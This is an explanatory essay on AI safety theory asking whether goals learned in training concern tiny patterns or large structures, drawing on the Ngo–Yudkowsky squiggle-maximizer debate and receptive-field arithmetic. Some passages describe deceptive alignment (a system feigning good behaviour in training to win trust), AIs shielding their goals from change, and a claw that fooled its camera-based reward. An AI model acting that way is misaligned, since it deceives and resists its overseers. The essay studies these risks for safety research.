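# Do Learned AI Goals Track Large-Scale Structure or Fine-Grained Patterns?

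## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of modern AI systems choose a network, a set of data and a way of scoring, rather than writing rules for what the finished system will do. A training procedure then adjusts the network until it scores well. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, worry that a system trained this way could end up with a goal that nobody chose. They disagree about whether to expect such a goal to concern a small physical pattern, a detail of the images the system receives, a kind of object or the condition of a whole society.

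Suppose a company trains a robot to wash dishes, and a supervisor scores each session from camera footage of the drying rack. After some months the robot washes well, and the company wants to know what goal, if any, it has learned. Several goals fit everything it has done so far. The goal may be a smooth arrangement of molecules that happens to occur on clean glaze, a white gleam in the camera image, clean plates, or even a town where nobody falls ill from dirty dishes. In the training kitchen, washing the plates serves all four. If the robot were put in charge of a ceramics factory, it would act differently depending on its goal. It might fill vats with glaze and make no plates, point a lamp at the lens, produce many clean plates, or work on the town's water supply.

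The gleam example resembles a real case. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a claw that developers trained with human feedback to grab a ball. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

Watching the robot for longer would rule out some candidate goals, but would always leave more than one. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal and a model of the world. A robot whose goal is clean plates, and which takes a gleam as proof that a plate is clean, acts just like a robot whose goal is the gleam.

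### How training could produce a goal

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In the basic form of training, the network produces an output for an example, and the training procedure computes a number for how bad that output was. The procedure then nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the number smaller, and repeats this over a huge number of examples. In reinforcement learning, the outputs are actions, and the procedure strengthens whatever tended to precede high reward. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

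The training examples never fully determine which function a network learns, because many functions fit them but differ on other inputs. A learning method's tendency to learn some of these functions rather than others is its *inductive bias*. Researchers often describe current methods as biased towards simple functions. Ngo and colleagues suggest that "follow instructions" may be simpler for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". They cite InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. Much of the dispute over learned goals is about what counts as simple for a network.

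Here, a system's *goal* is what its choices are organised to bring about, to the extent that it has one. This may differ from the objective its developers trained it on. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* separates an agent's "design objectives" from the agent's own goals. In his example, insects have evolved instincts that lead them to contribute to complex societies they don't understand. *Inner misalignment* means that a trained system has a goal that differs from the training objective. The robot would be inner misaligned if the supervisor's scores accurately tracked clean plates but it still came out of training pursuing glaze molecules. If the scores rewarded gleam and the robot pursued gleam, the fault would be in the scoring.

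The usual view is that a network would build a goal from its features. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network computes and can use, such as "edge here" or "this is a dog". A *representation* is the internal activity by which a network encodes such properties. A network can learn features without being trained on each one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes an image network that was trained only to classify photographs and learned to detect windows, wheels and car bodies as intermediate steps in detecting cars.

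Researchers do not always distinguish "representation" from "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers use "feature" for single neurons, for directions in the space of a network's activity and for parts of a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends the distinction philosophers make between the vehicle that carries a message and the content of the message. It helps to use "representation" for the vehicle and "feature" for the content, because the size of the vehicle has little to do with the size of what it describes. For example, a single number inside a network could encode an event as large as a riot in a city.

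PlaNet, a planning agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, shows how a goal could be defined over features. It has three trained parts, which estimate the current state from observations, predict how an action would change that state, and predict how much reward a state would bring. To act, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the results and refines its plan towards the best of them. If φ(s) lists the features of a predicted outcome s, and g turns that list into a score, the agent looks for the plan whose outcome has the highest g(φ(s)). The features that g weighs most heavily determine what the goal is about. Two agents could therefore share the same φ but have different goals, if one's g gives most weight to "gleam" and the other's to "clean plate".

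Most networks have no part labelled "reward model", and it is an open question how far they plan in this way without one. There is some evidence that they can hold something goal-like. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a language model lists of small programming tasks. They found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from one point in a text to another) whose combined output encoded the next task before the model began to write it. They then copied that output from a Python program into a C++ program. When they took it from the indentation at the start of the line, the model carried out at least a recognisable part of the same operation, in different code, about 87 per cent of the time. The copied output therefore seems to have specified the operation but not the exact characters. But the prompt supplied these goals, and each lasted for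 a few lines of code, so the experiment is evidence about how a network can hold a goal and provides little evidence about which lasting goals training produces.

### Grain, scope and level of abstraction

"Large-scale goal" is an ambiguous phrase, and a lot of confusion comes in through it.

*Grain* is the size, in space or time, of the pattern a goal is about. A rough test is how much of the world one would have to inspect to tell whether a single instance is present. This would be a few nanometres for a molecule, a whole room for tidiness, and several minutes for a melody. *Scope* is the region and period in which events affect how well the goal is met. *Level of abstraction* is how many different detailed arrangements count as the same thing. Features also have a grain and a level of abstraction.

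| Goal | Grain | Scope | Level of abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as possible of one exact molecule, anywhere, ever | nanometres | the reachable universe | low |
| As many copies as possible of that molecule in this test tube by noon | nanometres | one tube, one morning | low |
| As many molecules as possible, of whatever shape, that block a certain enzyme, in this test tube by noon | nanometres | one tube, one morning | higher |
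| This room tidy tonight | metres | one room, one evening | high |
| Every object in this room exactly where a photograph shows it, tonight | metres | one room, one evening | low |
| Fair courts in every country from now on | institutions, over years | the planet, indefinitely | high |

The two goals about copying a molecule differ only in scope. The goals of tidying the room and matching the photograph differ only in level of abstraction, since many arrangements would make the room tidy but only one would match the photograph.

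A goal can have wide scope without large grain, though the two are easy to confuse. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* defines its imaginary agent by a utility function, a rule that scores every possible history by the number of paperclips times the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Such an agent would need mines, factories and eventually spacecraft, but its goal would still be about an object a few centimetres long. Evidence that a system plans far ahead therefore doesn't show how large the grain of its goal is. Ngo and colleagues describe something close to scope with the term "broadly-scoped", which they use for goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. Their argument that such goals are dangerous also depends on scope. A machine that only has to fetch a coffee benefits from surviving until the coffee arrives,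 while one whose goal covers centuries benefits from survival, money and influence for as long as it can keep them.

The three terms also sort out a puzzle in Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) about the goal of a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. Whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese is a question about level of abstraction. Whether it would go for the cheese or its proteins, if someone separated them, concerns grain. Whether it would still go for cheese in another maze, or for cheese it could only eat later, concerns scope. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, since one can always add another clause to the description of a goal. That seems too strong for the purpose here, because one can swap or split the cheese and watch where the mouse goes. A short series of such tests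 could rule out most goals of the wrong size, although no series would single out one goal.

### Representing, depending on and optimising for

Evidence about trained networks comes in three kinds that are easy to confuse. It may show that a network *represents* a property, meaning that the network's internal activity encodes it. It may show that the network's behaviour *depends on* the property, meaning that changing the property, or the network's encoding of it, changes what the network does. Or it may show that the network *optimises for* the property, meaning that the network would bring about as much of the property as it could if it had many options and searched them hard.

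Researchers usually study what a network represents with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may make little use of it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. Their probes could read how deeply nested each position was, yet when they erased the directions that carried nesting depth, accuracy on the harder versions of the task did not fall at all. When they instead cut the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs dropped by about 97 percentage points, compared with one or two for a random link. These are toy networks with two layers. Further tests also suggested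 that the link draws on some of the erased information, so the results don't show that the networks leave that information unused.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap in a model that gives true-or-false answers. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the answers much more often than removing features that only the probe relied on. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in image networks that count objects. At some places in the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but altering the activity there changed the answer.

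A model's behaviour can also depend on something that the model doesn't pursue as a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through small mazes towards a goal square. Probes recovered a coarse map of the maze from the model's internal activity, including roughly where it was and where it had to go. One version of the maze contained a useless key, with no door to open. The model reached the goal square in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves went towards the key. Its behaviour therefore depended on the key to some extent, but this doesn't establish that it would seek or make keys in other settings if it were free to do so. The key may distract the model only in mazes, or the model may move towards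 it because keys matter in many of the puzzles in its training data.

What a system would optimise for is the hardest of the three to observe, because it concerns situations that training seldom contains. A scoring function trained on ordinary kitchens still assigns a number to every state a planner could consider, and the highest-scoring state may not look like a kitchen. Most of the cases from grammars, image classifiers, games, language models and reward training bear on what a network represents or what its behaviour depends on. Few involve an intensive search for the highest-scoring outcome, which is what the people who started this debate had in mind.

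### Where the question came from

The debate began with a thought experiment. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* describes a hypothetical AI that values something humans would consider almost worthless, such as the number of paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles in the universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, introduced it on a mailing list as a paperclip maximizer. He has since said that he meant inner misalignment, where people train a system for one goal and its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to them. The name was changed to make this clearer, as many readers had taken it as a story about people who ask a machine for paperclips and get far too many. In 2024 Ngo argued that the pull towards simplicity could lead very intelligent systems to goals of this kind. A reader objected that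 learned goals should concern large structures, just as the deeper features of image networks cover large parts of a picture.

The answer matters most to people who try to predict or recognise misaligned goals. If learned goals are mostly distorted versions of human concepts such as approval or obedience, researchers can build probes for those concepts and design tests in which the distorted and intended versions would lead to different actions. If learned goals concern molecular shapes or statistical quirks of images, a search guided by human vocabulary could miss them. Barez and colleagues note that most interpretability research focuses on concepts humans readily understand, and that concepts without a good human name remain underexplored.

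The scale of learned goals matters less to whether such systems would be dangerous. In reply to Ngo, Yudkowsky wrote that small squiggles are a natural guess, but that neither his later predictions nor his case for policy depends on their size. His argument depends on the pattern being worthless, and he added that nickel squiggles as large as a solar system would be worth no more. Finding that learned goals are large-scale would not affect that argument, though it would give researchers a better idea of what to look for.

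## The squiggle maximizer: the argument for tiny patterns

Two arguments lead to the squiggle maximizer, and people often treat them as one, though either could be right without the other. Yudkowsky's is about what happens when a powerful system searches hard for the best way to meet a goal it already has. He argues that if the goal counts items, the best plan makes each item tiny. Ngo's is about which goals a system would come to have, and it depends on what makes a goal simple.

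### Packing in more items

Yudkowsky gave his version of the argument in a 2024 exchange with Ngo. He wrote that under a very wide variety of goals, each thing of the right kind scores one point, so you score the most points by making each thing as small as it can be and still count. He thinks people already behave a bit like this. They don't make paperclips the size of skyscrapers, and they buy cookies for a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars, because overspending on one piece of fun leaves less for the next.

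An invented example, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows what the argument assumes. Suppose an agent has 1,000 units of material. An item of width s uses up s³ units, as a solid cube would, and is worth s^a points. The agent can make 1,000/s³ items, so its total score is

1,000/s³ × s^a = 1,000 × s^(a−3)

If a is below 3, the total falls as s grows, so the smallest size gives the highest total. If a is above 3, the largest size does. If a is exactly 3, size makes no difference.

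| | 1,000 items of width 1 | One item of width 10 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1,000 points | 1 point |
| a = 4 | 1,000 points | 10,000 points |

The exponent a measures how fast an item's worth grows with its width. When a is 0, every item scores one point whatever its size, which is the case Yudkowsky describes. When a is 3, worth is proportional to material, so cutting a big item into small ones doesn't change the total. When a is above 3, one big item is worth more than all the small ones the same material would make, because worth depends on something about the item as a whole. For example, if the agent valued connections, and every unit of material in an item connected to every other, the number of connections would grow roughly with the square of the volume. Then a would be about 6, and the agent would build one enormous item.

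The best size also depends on whether each item needs a fixed amount of extra material. If every item needed 4 units of packaging, whatever its size, and a were 2, the best width would be 2 rather than the smallest possible. And if a hundred items would satisfy the goal completely, the agent has no reason to shrink them once it has enough material to make a hundred. So the argument works for goals that count items without limit and under which bigger items aren't worth the extra material. Yudkowsky may well be right that a great many possible goals are like this, but training might not be equally likely to produce each possible goal.

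Packing shrinks items only to the smallest size at which they still count under the goal's definition. An agent that wanted as many dogs as possible would breed very small dogs, but it wouldn't make molecules unless its concept of a dog were loose enough to include them. An agent that wanted as many fair courts as possible would set up a vast number of little courts, but each would still need a judge and a dispute. So packing favours the smallest size a concept allows, but it doesn't show that the concept is of something tiny. How loose learned concepts are is an empirical question. Bill Hibbard once proposed building an AI to produce human smiles, and the old worry that such an AI would make microscopic smiley faces depends on how loose its concept of a smile would be.

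### Ngo's argument from simplicity

In July 2024 Ngo gave another argument for tiny patterns, as an attempt to restate Yudkowsky's idea in terms that made sense to him. The argument is that more intelligent systems have more compressed representations, that the simplest goals resemble squiggle maximization, and that AIs will therefore tend towards such goals as they become more intelligent. Ngo warned that he didn't necessarily endorse this argument or expect Yudkowsky to.

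Ngo takes intelligence to be the ability to discover patterns and use them. Someone who recognises a cat in a grid of pixels can store "cat", plus whatever details don't follow from it, instead of every pixel. File compression programs work in roughly the same way. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has long argued that intelligence is about compression, and he created a prize for compressing text. Ngo thinks the success of networks that learn by predicting raw data vindicates Hutter. Ngo doesn't say which part of training would do the compressing. He thinks we can say that intelligent machines compress data without knowing how they do it, just as we can say that good science finds compact theories without knowing whether scientists get them from arguments or from dreams.

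The second premise needs a definition. A goal is *decomposable* if its total value is the sum of values assigned separately to parts: V = v(part 1) + v(part 2) + … An agent with such a goal needs a rule v for valuing one part, and needs no further rules for how the parts interact. This is why Ngo expects decomposable goals to be simpler. He lists four kinds, according to whether the sum runs over moments, places, possible worlds or features of an outcome. The examples here are invented:

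| Sum over | A goal that decomposes this way | A goal that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Moments | as many minutes of silence as possible | a tune with its notes in the right order |
| Places | as much gold as possible, anywhere | matching statues at opposite ends of a square |
| Possible worlds | the highest average number of paperclips, weighted by probability | the best possible worst case |
| Features | some points for warmth plus some for light | a lock and its key, each worthless alone |

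Ngo gave risk aversion as a reason why a goal might not decompose over possible worlds, but a reader pointed out that standard risk aversion does decompose. Suppose an agent values money by its square root. An even chance of 100 dollars or nothing is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, while a certain 36 dollars is worth 6. The agent is risk-averse, because it prefers the 36 dollars to a gamble that pays 50 dollars on average, but it still evaluates the gamble by adding up separate values for separate worlds. Goals fail to decompose this way only under some less standard theories of risk. The correction slightly widens the class of goals that Ngo counts as simple.

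Decomposability over places is the kind that matters for squiggles. Ngo holds that a goal is more decomposable the smaller its parts are. One can check a few cubic nanometres for a molecule of a certain shape, but nobody could evaluate freedom or justice in so small a volume, even in principle. This seems to merge whether a goal can be split into parts with how small those parts are. An agent that scores every town for the health of its residents and adds up the scores has a decomposable goal, but its parts are the size of towns. The argument favours molecules over towns only if v, the rule for scoring each part, is also shorter to write down for a region a nanometre wide than for a town. That is plausible for an agent that describes the world atom by atom, but much less so for one that already has a concept of health.

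Ngo also expects the simplest goals to have broad scope. An agent that wants many squiggles in one room has to know where the room ends, and "room" is a human concept with many edge cases, such as doorways, balconies and tents. "In our light cone", meaning everywhere that something travelling no faster than light could reach, has a precise physical definition. Ngo first wrote about goals with no bounds, until Scott Garrabrant pointed out that unbounded utility functions break standard rules of rational choice.

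A system that made squiggles instead of doing its job would score badly in training. Ngo argues that a squiggle goal could still arise through *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with some other goal behaves well in training because it has worked out that people will then trust it. Almost any goal of broad scope could lead to this behaviour, so the behaviour would do little to constrain the goal, and regularisation (the parts of a training method that push towards simpler solutions) could keep simplifying it. A system might even start with the right goal and drift towards squiggles with no visible change in its behaviour.

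Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how simple goals can replace complex ones. In this process, an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler value with broader scope, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. The agent has to trade simplicity against conservatism, Ngo's term for keeping what it already values. He also describes an opposite process, value concretization, in which values become narrower and more specific. He suggests that if a hidden goal rarely affects what a system does, it may be simpler for training to discard that goal and let human values drive the behaviour directly. A pressure towards simplicity could therefore either shrink such a goal into a squiggle or delete it, and Ngo's 2024 argument doesn't show which is more likely.

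### The comparison with hedonic utilitarianism

Ngo's best evidence that minds can come to value tiny patterns comes from moral philosophy. Utilitarians hold that people should bring about as much welfare as possible, and they treat honesty, dignity and kindness as rough guides to doing so. They disagree about what welfare is. Some think it is a list of goods, which needs a lot of specifying. Others think it is the satisfaction of preferences, which removes the need for a list but counts a pointless preference as much as any other. Hedonic utilitarians count only pleasure, and the most extreme of them would like to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, whether or not it forms human minds. Ngo says this goal will be a type of squiggle maximization once scientists know which small brain circuits produce pleasure most efficiently.

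Readers objected that few philosophers are pure hedonists, and Ngo agreed that most people who call themselves hedonic utilitarians aren't fully committed to the view. He still found it striking that they care about hedonium at all. He was also somewhat worried that more intelligent people seem more sympathetic to the view. One reader replied that the range of human intelligence is too narrow to tell us what something much smarter would do.

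The comparison shows that a mind can reason its way from many ordinary concerns to a single value that most people find bizarre. It is weaker evidence about training, because people get there by arguing explicitly about ethics, and nobody has shown that adjusting a network's weights does anything similar. The comparison also relies on the packing argument to reach tiny patterns. Simplifying a moral theory may leave someone with pleasure as the only good, but whole animals living whole lives could still be the ones feeling it. The hedonist gets to tiny circuits by asking how to produce the most pleasure from a given amount of matter.

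### Whether a shorter description changes the goal

The step from compressed representations to simple goals drew the most resistance. A commenter, sunwillrise, objected that a goal's description can get shorter without the goal changing. For example, a rather dumb AI might have to pick a number from 1 to 10, with the goal of picking 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. If it becomes smarter and acquires the concept of evenness, it can describe its goal as "pick an even number", which is shorter but accepts exactly the same numbers. An agent that gets a better *ontology* (the stock of concepts it uses to describe the world) will find shorter descriptions for most things, including its goals. According to sunwillrise, these shorter descriptions result from the better ontology and give no reason to expect the goal itself to become simpler.

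Ngo replied that translation between ontologies is rarely so clean. Suppose someone who thinks the earth is flat wants to reach its edge, then learns that it is round. Keeping exactly the same goal would be very complicated, because they would have to describe a world in which the known laws of physics are wrong and all the photographs from space are fakes. They are more likely to adopt a similar goal that is simple in the new ontology, such as going into space or reaching one of the poles.

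Concepts that survive but turn out to be messy create a weaker version of the same pressure. People once thought air was a basic substance, but it is a mixture of about 78 per cent nitrogen, 21 per cent oxygen and 0.93 per cent argon. An agent with a goal about air would have to decide how to treat slightly different mixtures, or the same mixture at a strange pressure. It could decide each case separately, making the goal very complex, or switch to a goal about gases in general, though the same problem would return if "gas" also turned out to be messy.

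Sunwillrise accepted that several old goals might merge into one new one, but still expected the new goal to match the old one closely. Ngo did not expect a close match, and they didn't resolve the disagreement. Each chose an example that favors his own view. Sunwillrise's is evenness, which sorts the numbers just as the old list did. Ngo's is the edge of the earth, which matches nothing once the earth is known to be round. Most goals that training might produce probably fall somewhere between the two. For example, "clean plate" still mostly makes sense after the discovery of molecules, with a few doubtful cases.

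Even where Ngo is right that goals change, his examples don't show them getting smaller. Going into space is no smaller a goal than reaching the edge of the earth, and the concept of gas is more abstract than the concept of air but about as fine-grained. A pressure towards tidy concepts leads to squiggles only if the tidiest concepts are also the smallest.

Smarter animals also don't seem to have simpler goals. Another commenter, rif a. sauros, pointed out that a dog's goals look more complex than a paramecium's, and a person's more complex than a dog's. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. A smarter mind may represent any one thing more compactly, but it also represents many things that a simpler mind doesn't, so the total can still grow. Sunwillrise added that his own moral goals had become more complicated since childhood.

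This is suggestive, but evolution shaped animals under very different constraints, and people judge the complexity of a dog's goals in human terms. Ngo could also say that nothing alive is intelligent enough for the effect to show. That would protect the argument but leave it with hardly any evidence in its favour.

### Simple and small are different things

The length of a description depends on the language. An atom-by-atom specification of a dog would be extremely long, but English has a word for it. One standard mathematical measure of a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, which also varies with the programming language. The lengths in two languages can differ by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This limit is little help for comparing goals, because the translator may be far longer than any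 of the goals. In *In defense of epicycles*, Endress (2022) similarly argues that any workable notion of simplicity in psychology must account for the computational machinery that humans have evolved for learning and for using what they learn.

Ngo had already applied this thought to AI in *Value systematization*. A goal is simple for an agent if the agent can state it easily with the concepts it already uses to predict the world. Even a superintelligence wouldn't predict everything from particles. Like people, it would have concepts at many scales. "Maximise power" or "maximise intelligence" might be quite simple to state in those concepts, and much closer to its original values than molecular squiggles are. He thought "maximise human flourishing" might be nearly as simple.

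This seems to be the most serious problem for the 2024 argument, because one can fully accept the pull towards simplicity without expecting it to lead to anything small. Leon Lang's objection to Ngo, which starts from image networks, concerns the same weakness.

In most of Ngo's examples, systematization leads to larger-scale values. He lists six values that an AI might hold after systematizing those it learned early in training. Four are influence over humans, power over the world, benevolence towards other agents, and doing what a human would have wanted in some idealised setting. A fifth is high reward. Only the sixth, molecular squiggles, is a tiny pattern, and Ngo attaches a caution to it.

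One commenter on that post suggested a reason for the upward direction. People model the world at many levels, from atoms through individuals and social groups to countries and civilisation, with fewer things at each higher level. Someone who often reasons at a high level will translate their values into its terms, so that "I like Bob and Alice" becomes "I like people". The commenter thought that an ideal agent would use the translated value as a shortcut and still care about Bob and Alice, but that humans lose track of the difference. Ngo thought the change could go deeper, because a higher-level concept often changes what lower-level ones mean, as Darwin's theory changed what it means for animals to be well fitted to their surroundings. On both accounts, simpler values tend to be about larger things.

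Another reader doubted that a simple goal would be about the physical universe. A network turns digital inputs into digital outputs, so if training simplifies anything, it simplifies the mapping between them. A goal about how matter is arranged across the universe wouldn't be simple for such a system. If that is right, the white gleam in the dishwashing robot's camera image is a better candidate for a simple goal than the molecules of the glaze.

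### Ngo's revisions

In a second post, Ngo weakened the argument in several places. He distinguished having compressed representations from having *only* compressed representations. In theory, all of chemistry follows from the Standard Model of particle physics, but working out anything about everyday objects that way is very hard. Humans and language models store huge numbers of facts they could in principle derive, because looking them up is faster. A new compressed theory may even make a mind larger, since the mind has to store the theory alongside everything else.

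Ngo proposed *systematicity* in place of compression. He meant the extent to which an agent keeps its representations in a hierarchy, so that it could rederive the ones at the bottom from simple ones at the top. His example is a park ranger who knows many facts about the animals in the park and then learns the theory of evolution. The ranger keeps the facts but can now group them under concepts such as "kin altruism" and make better guesses about species that are new to the park. Ngo also compared a mind with simple representations to a company with few employees, and a mind with systematic ones to a company with few competing power blocs. He admitted that he couldn't rigorously justify the claim that intelligence brings systematicity.

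The change matters for the scale of goals, perhaps more than Ngo allowed. A systematic mind keeps its large-scale concepts, so its goals can still be about them. The principle at the top of a hierarchy can also concern something large, such as the ranger's principle about populations over many generations.

Ngo doubted that an agent's beliefs would become tidy while its goals stayed complicated. This was partly because he sees no clean line between the two, since wanting something is much like believing that it would be good. He also thought that an agent with many conflicting goals would struggle to act coherently. An agent that pursues its goals hard will keep running into cases that its categories don't cover, and it must either settle them arbitrarily, which makes its goals more complex, or look for a principle that unifies them. This is a reasonable argument for expecting goals to become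 more orderly, but it gives no particular reason to expect them to be about tiny patterns.

Ngo's last revision is that the process might not run to its end. People will try to stop it with tools for inspecting networks and training on deliberately difficult cases. He found it very plausible that they would succeed, but didn't want to rely on it. He put more weight on the AIs stopping it themselves. An agent has a reason to keep its current goals from changing much, and it might give up some intelligence or capability to protect them. Unlike human oversight, this motive would still restrain an arbitrarily intelligent system.

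He had made a similar point in *Value systematization*, where he guessed that early human-level AIs would be more conservative about their goals than people are, because human brains face tighter limits on size and data and so need simplicity more. He called this an intuition and noted that it counts mainly against squiggles and much less against other bad goals. For example, keeping a goal of gaining influence over people would not make an AI safer.

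### Yudkowsky's odds

In the 2024 exchange, Ngo asked Yudkowsky how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would primarily value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky said maybe 1:3 against, meaning that one uncontrolled superintelligence in four would spend most of its resources on them. He admitted that he hadn't considered the question before that day, and said only that the figure didn't sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. At two orders of magnitude, the odds could be anywhere from 1:300 to 100:3, or a probability of about 0.3 to 97 per cent. The estimate shows that Yudkowsky takes tiny squiggles seriously, but it is too loose to support much else.

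He also would not have been shocked if the goals of such systems turned out far more complicated than human ones. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, might produce internal preferences much faster than evolution and ordinary learning produce them in animals. A good share of those preferences might also survive when the system reflected on them, though he thought this much less likely. If they didn't, some odd, detailed noise might still get into the system's first attempt at reflection and become fixed there.

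Neither possibility is easy to reconcile with a steady pull towards simple goals, and Ngo has since noted that Yudkowsky disagrees with his emphasis on compression. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting small squiggles doesn't depend on compression. If just one part of a large, untidy set of goals is always better satisfied by more of some item, a system that searches hard enough has a reason to make those items as small as the goal allows.

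## The image network objection: the argument for large structures

Ngo's argument for tiny patterns relies on goals that an agent can evaluate one small region at a time. Leon Lang, a doctoral student in AI safety at the University of Amsterdam, replied in a comment that appears in *All of Leon Lang's Comments + Replies* that convolutional image networks already process their input region by region, yet learn to detect large things. Their first layers examine small patches of a picture separately, but a unit in a late layer may respond to a large part of the picture and signal something like "there is a dog here". Lang therefore expects an advanced AI to care about larger structures, because its features will depend on how distant parts of the world fit together. He also expects it to care about structures that extend over time, for example when it evaluates music or films.

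### How small windows add up

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image. At each position, the network multiplies every pixel under the grid by the matching weight and adds the results. Suppose a kernel has three rows that each read −1, 0, 1. Over a patch of even grey, the terms cancel and the output is 0. Over a patch that is black (0) except for a white (1) right-hand column, the output is 3. So this kernel detects vertical edges with the dark side on the left. The network uses the same nine weights everywhere, so if the picture shifts, the outputs shift with it.

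The outputs form a new grid, and the next layer slides its own kernels over that grid. Between layers, the network applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. This step lets a unit respond to an eye above a nose but not to either one alone. Without it, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of pixels, with each pixel contributing separately, much as places do in a decomposable goal.

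A unit's *receptive field* is the part of the input that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed how to calculate its size. Let k_l be the width of the kernel in layer l, and let s_l be the layer's *stride*, the number of places the kernel moves between one output and the next. Start from a single unit in the last layer and work backwards. If that unit depends on r_l neighbouring outputs of layer l, the first of those outputs covers k_l places in the layer's input, and each of the others adds s_l more:

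r_(l−1) = k_l + (r_l − 1) × s_l

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), which applies the rule to networks that reconstruct medical images, gives it in a slightly different arrangement. Subtracting 1 from both sides makes the pattern easier to see:

r_(l−1) − 1 = (k_l − 1) + s_l × (r_l − 1)

Each step back multiplies the width beyond the first place by the stride and then adds k_l − 1. Since the last unit has a width of 1, working all the way back to the image gives

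r = 1 + the sum over layers of (k_l − 1) × (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1))

where the product of strides counts as 1 for the first layer. For five layers of 3-by-3 kernels, a stride of 1 gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 pixels. A stride of 2 gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63.

| Number of 3-by-3 layers | Field width at stride 1 | Field width at stride 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 |
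| 4 | 9 | 31 |
| 5 | 11 | 63 |

To cover a picture 224 pixels wide, a common size, a network would need 112 of these layers at stride 1 or seven at stride 2. Pooling layers, which summarise small blocks of outputs, also widen the field. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) explains the calculation for both kinds of layer. The page for Araujo, Norris and Sim's software library, *receptive field*, lists a width of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and 1,507 for the deeper ResNet-152. The last units of either network can therefore depend on the whole of a picture 224 pixels wide.

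The same arithmetic applies to time. A recording may contain 16,000 numbers per second, so a field 11 numbers wide covers less than a thousandth of a second. With kernels of width 3 and a stride of 2, thirteen layers would cover a second and twenty-one would cover a four-minute song. Each unit would take in only three neighbouring values, but the last unit's output could still depend on whether the final chorus repeats the first.

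### Features, values and their composition

Lang put the objection more formally when Ngo replied. In his formula, a function f turns an observation, or a sequence of observations, into a list of features, and a function U turns the list into a number. The goal is U(f(x)), also written U∘f. This has the same form as g(φ(s)), the score that the planning agent PlaNet gives to a predicted outcome. Lang allows U to be a weighted sum of features or to reward some simple combinations of them.

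He calls f compressed if only a few features are active for any one input and those few are enough for predicting and acting. A photograph contains about 150,000 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), but f might turn it into "dog", "grass" and "running", with thousands of other features at zero. The output of f can be short even if f itself is not, and Lang guesses that a function this good at summarising would need a great many parameters. He thinks Ngo used "compressed" in his argument about intelligence to mean that a mind can describe an input briefly, but in his argument about goals to mean that a function can be written down briefly. A sparse and useful f is compressed in the first sense but may be far from compressed in the second. U might be as simple as "one point for a dog", but U∘f still contains everything the network learned about telling dogs from wolves, cushions and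 mops.

A tiny invented case shows that U∘f also need not split up over places, even when U is as simple as possible. Take a picture of two pixels, each either 0 or 1. Let f return a single feature, which is 1 if the pixels differ and 0 if they match, and let U return that feature unchanged. If the goal were a sum of separate values for the two places, v(left) + w(right), then it would have to satisfy

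v(0) + w(0) = 0 and v(1) + w(1) = 0

v(0) + w(1) = 1 and v(1) + w(0) = 1

Adding the two equations in the top line gives v(0) + v(1) + w(0) + w(1) = 0. Adding the two in the bottom line gives 2 for the same sum, so no such v and w exist. The goal decomposes over features, one of the four kinds of decomposition Ngo listed, but not over places, the kind he needed for squiggles. Lang's objection seriously weakens Ngo's argument here, because an agent can have a very simple rule for valuing its features without valuing the contents of any small region on its own.

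Ngo replied that he hadn't defined "representation" clearly, and that the representation of "dog" should include the neurons for "fur", "mouth", "nose" and "barks". If a single neuron for "dog" were the whole representation, every concept with its own neuron would be equally simple, and the word "simple" would be useless. He proposed counting all the information an agent needs to do things with the concept as part of the representation.

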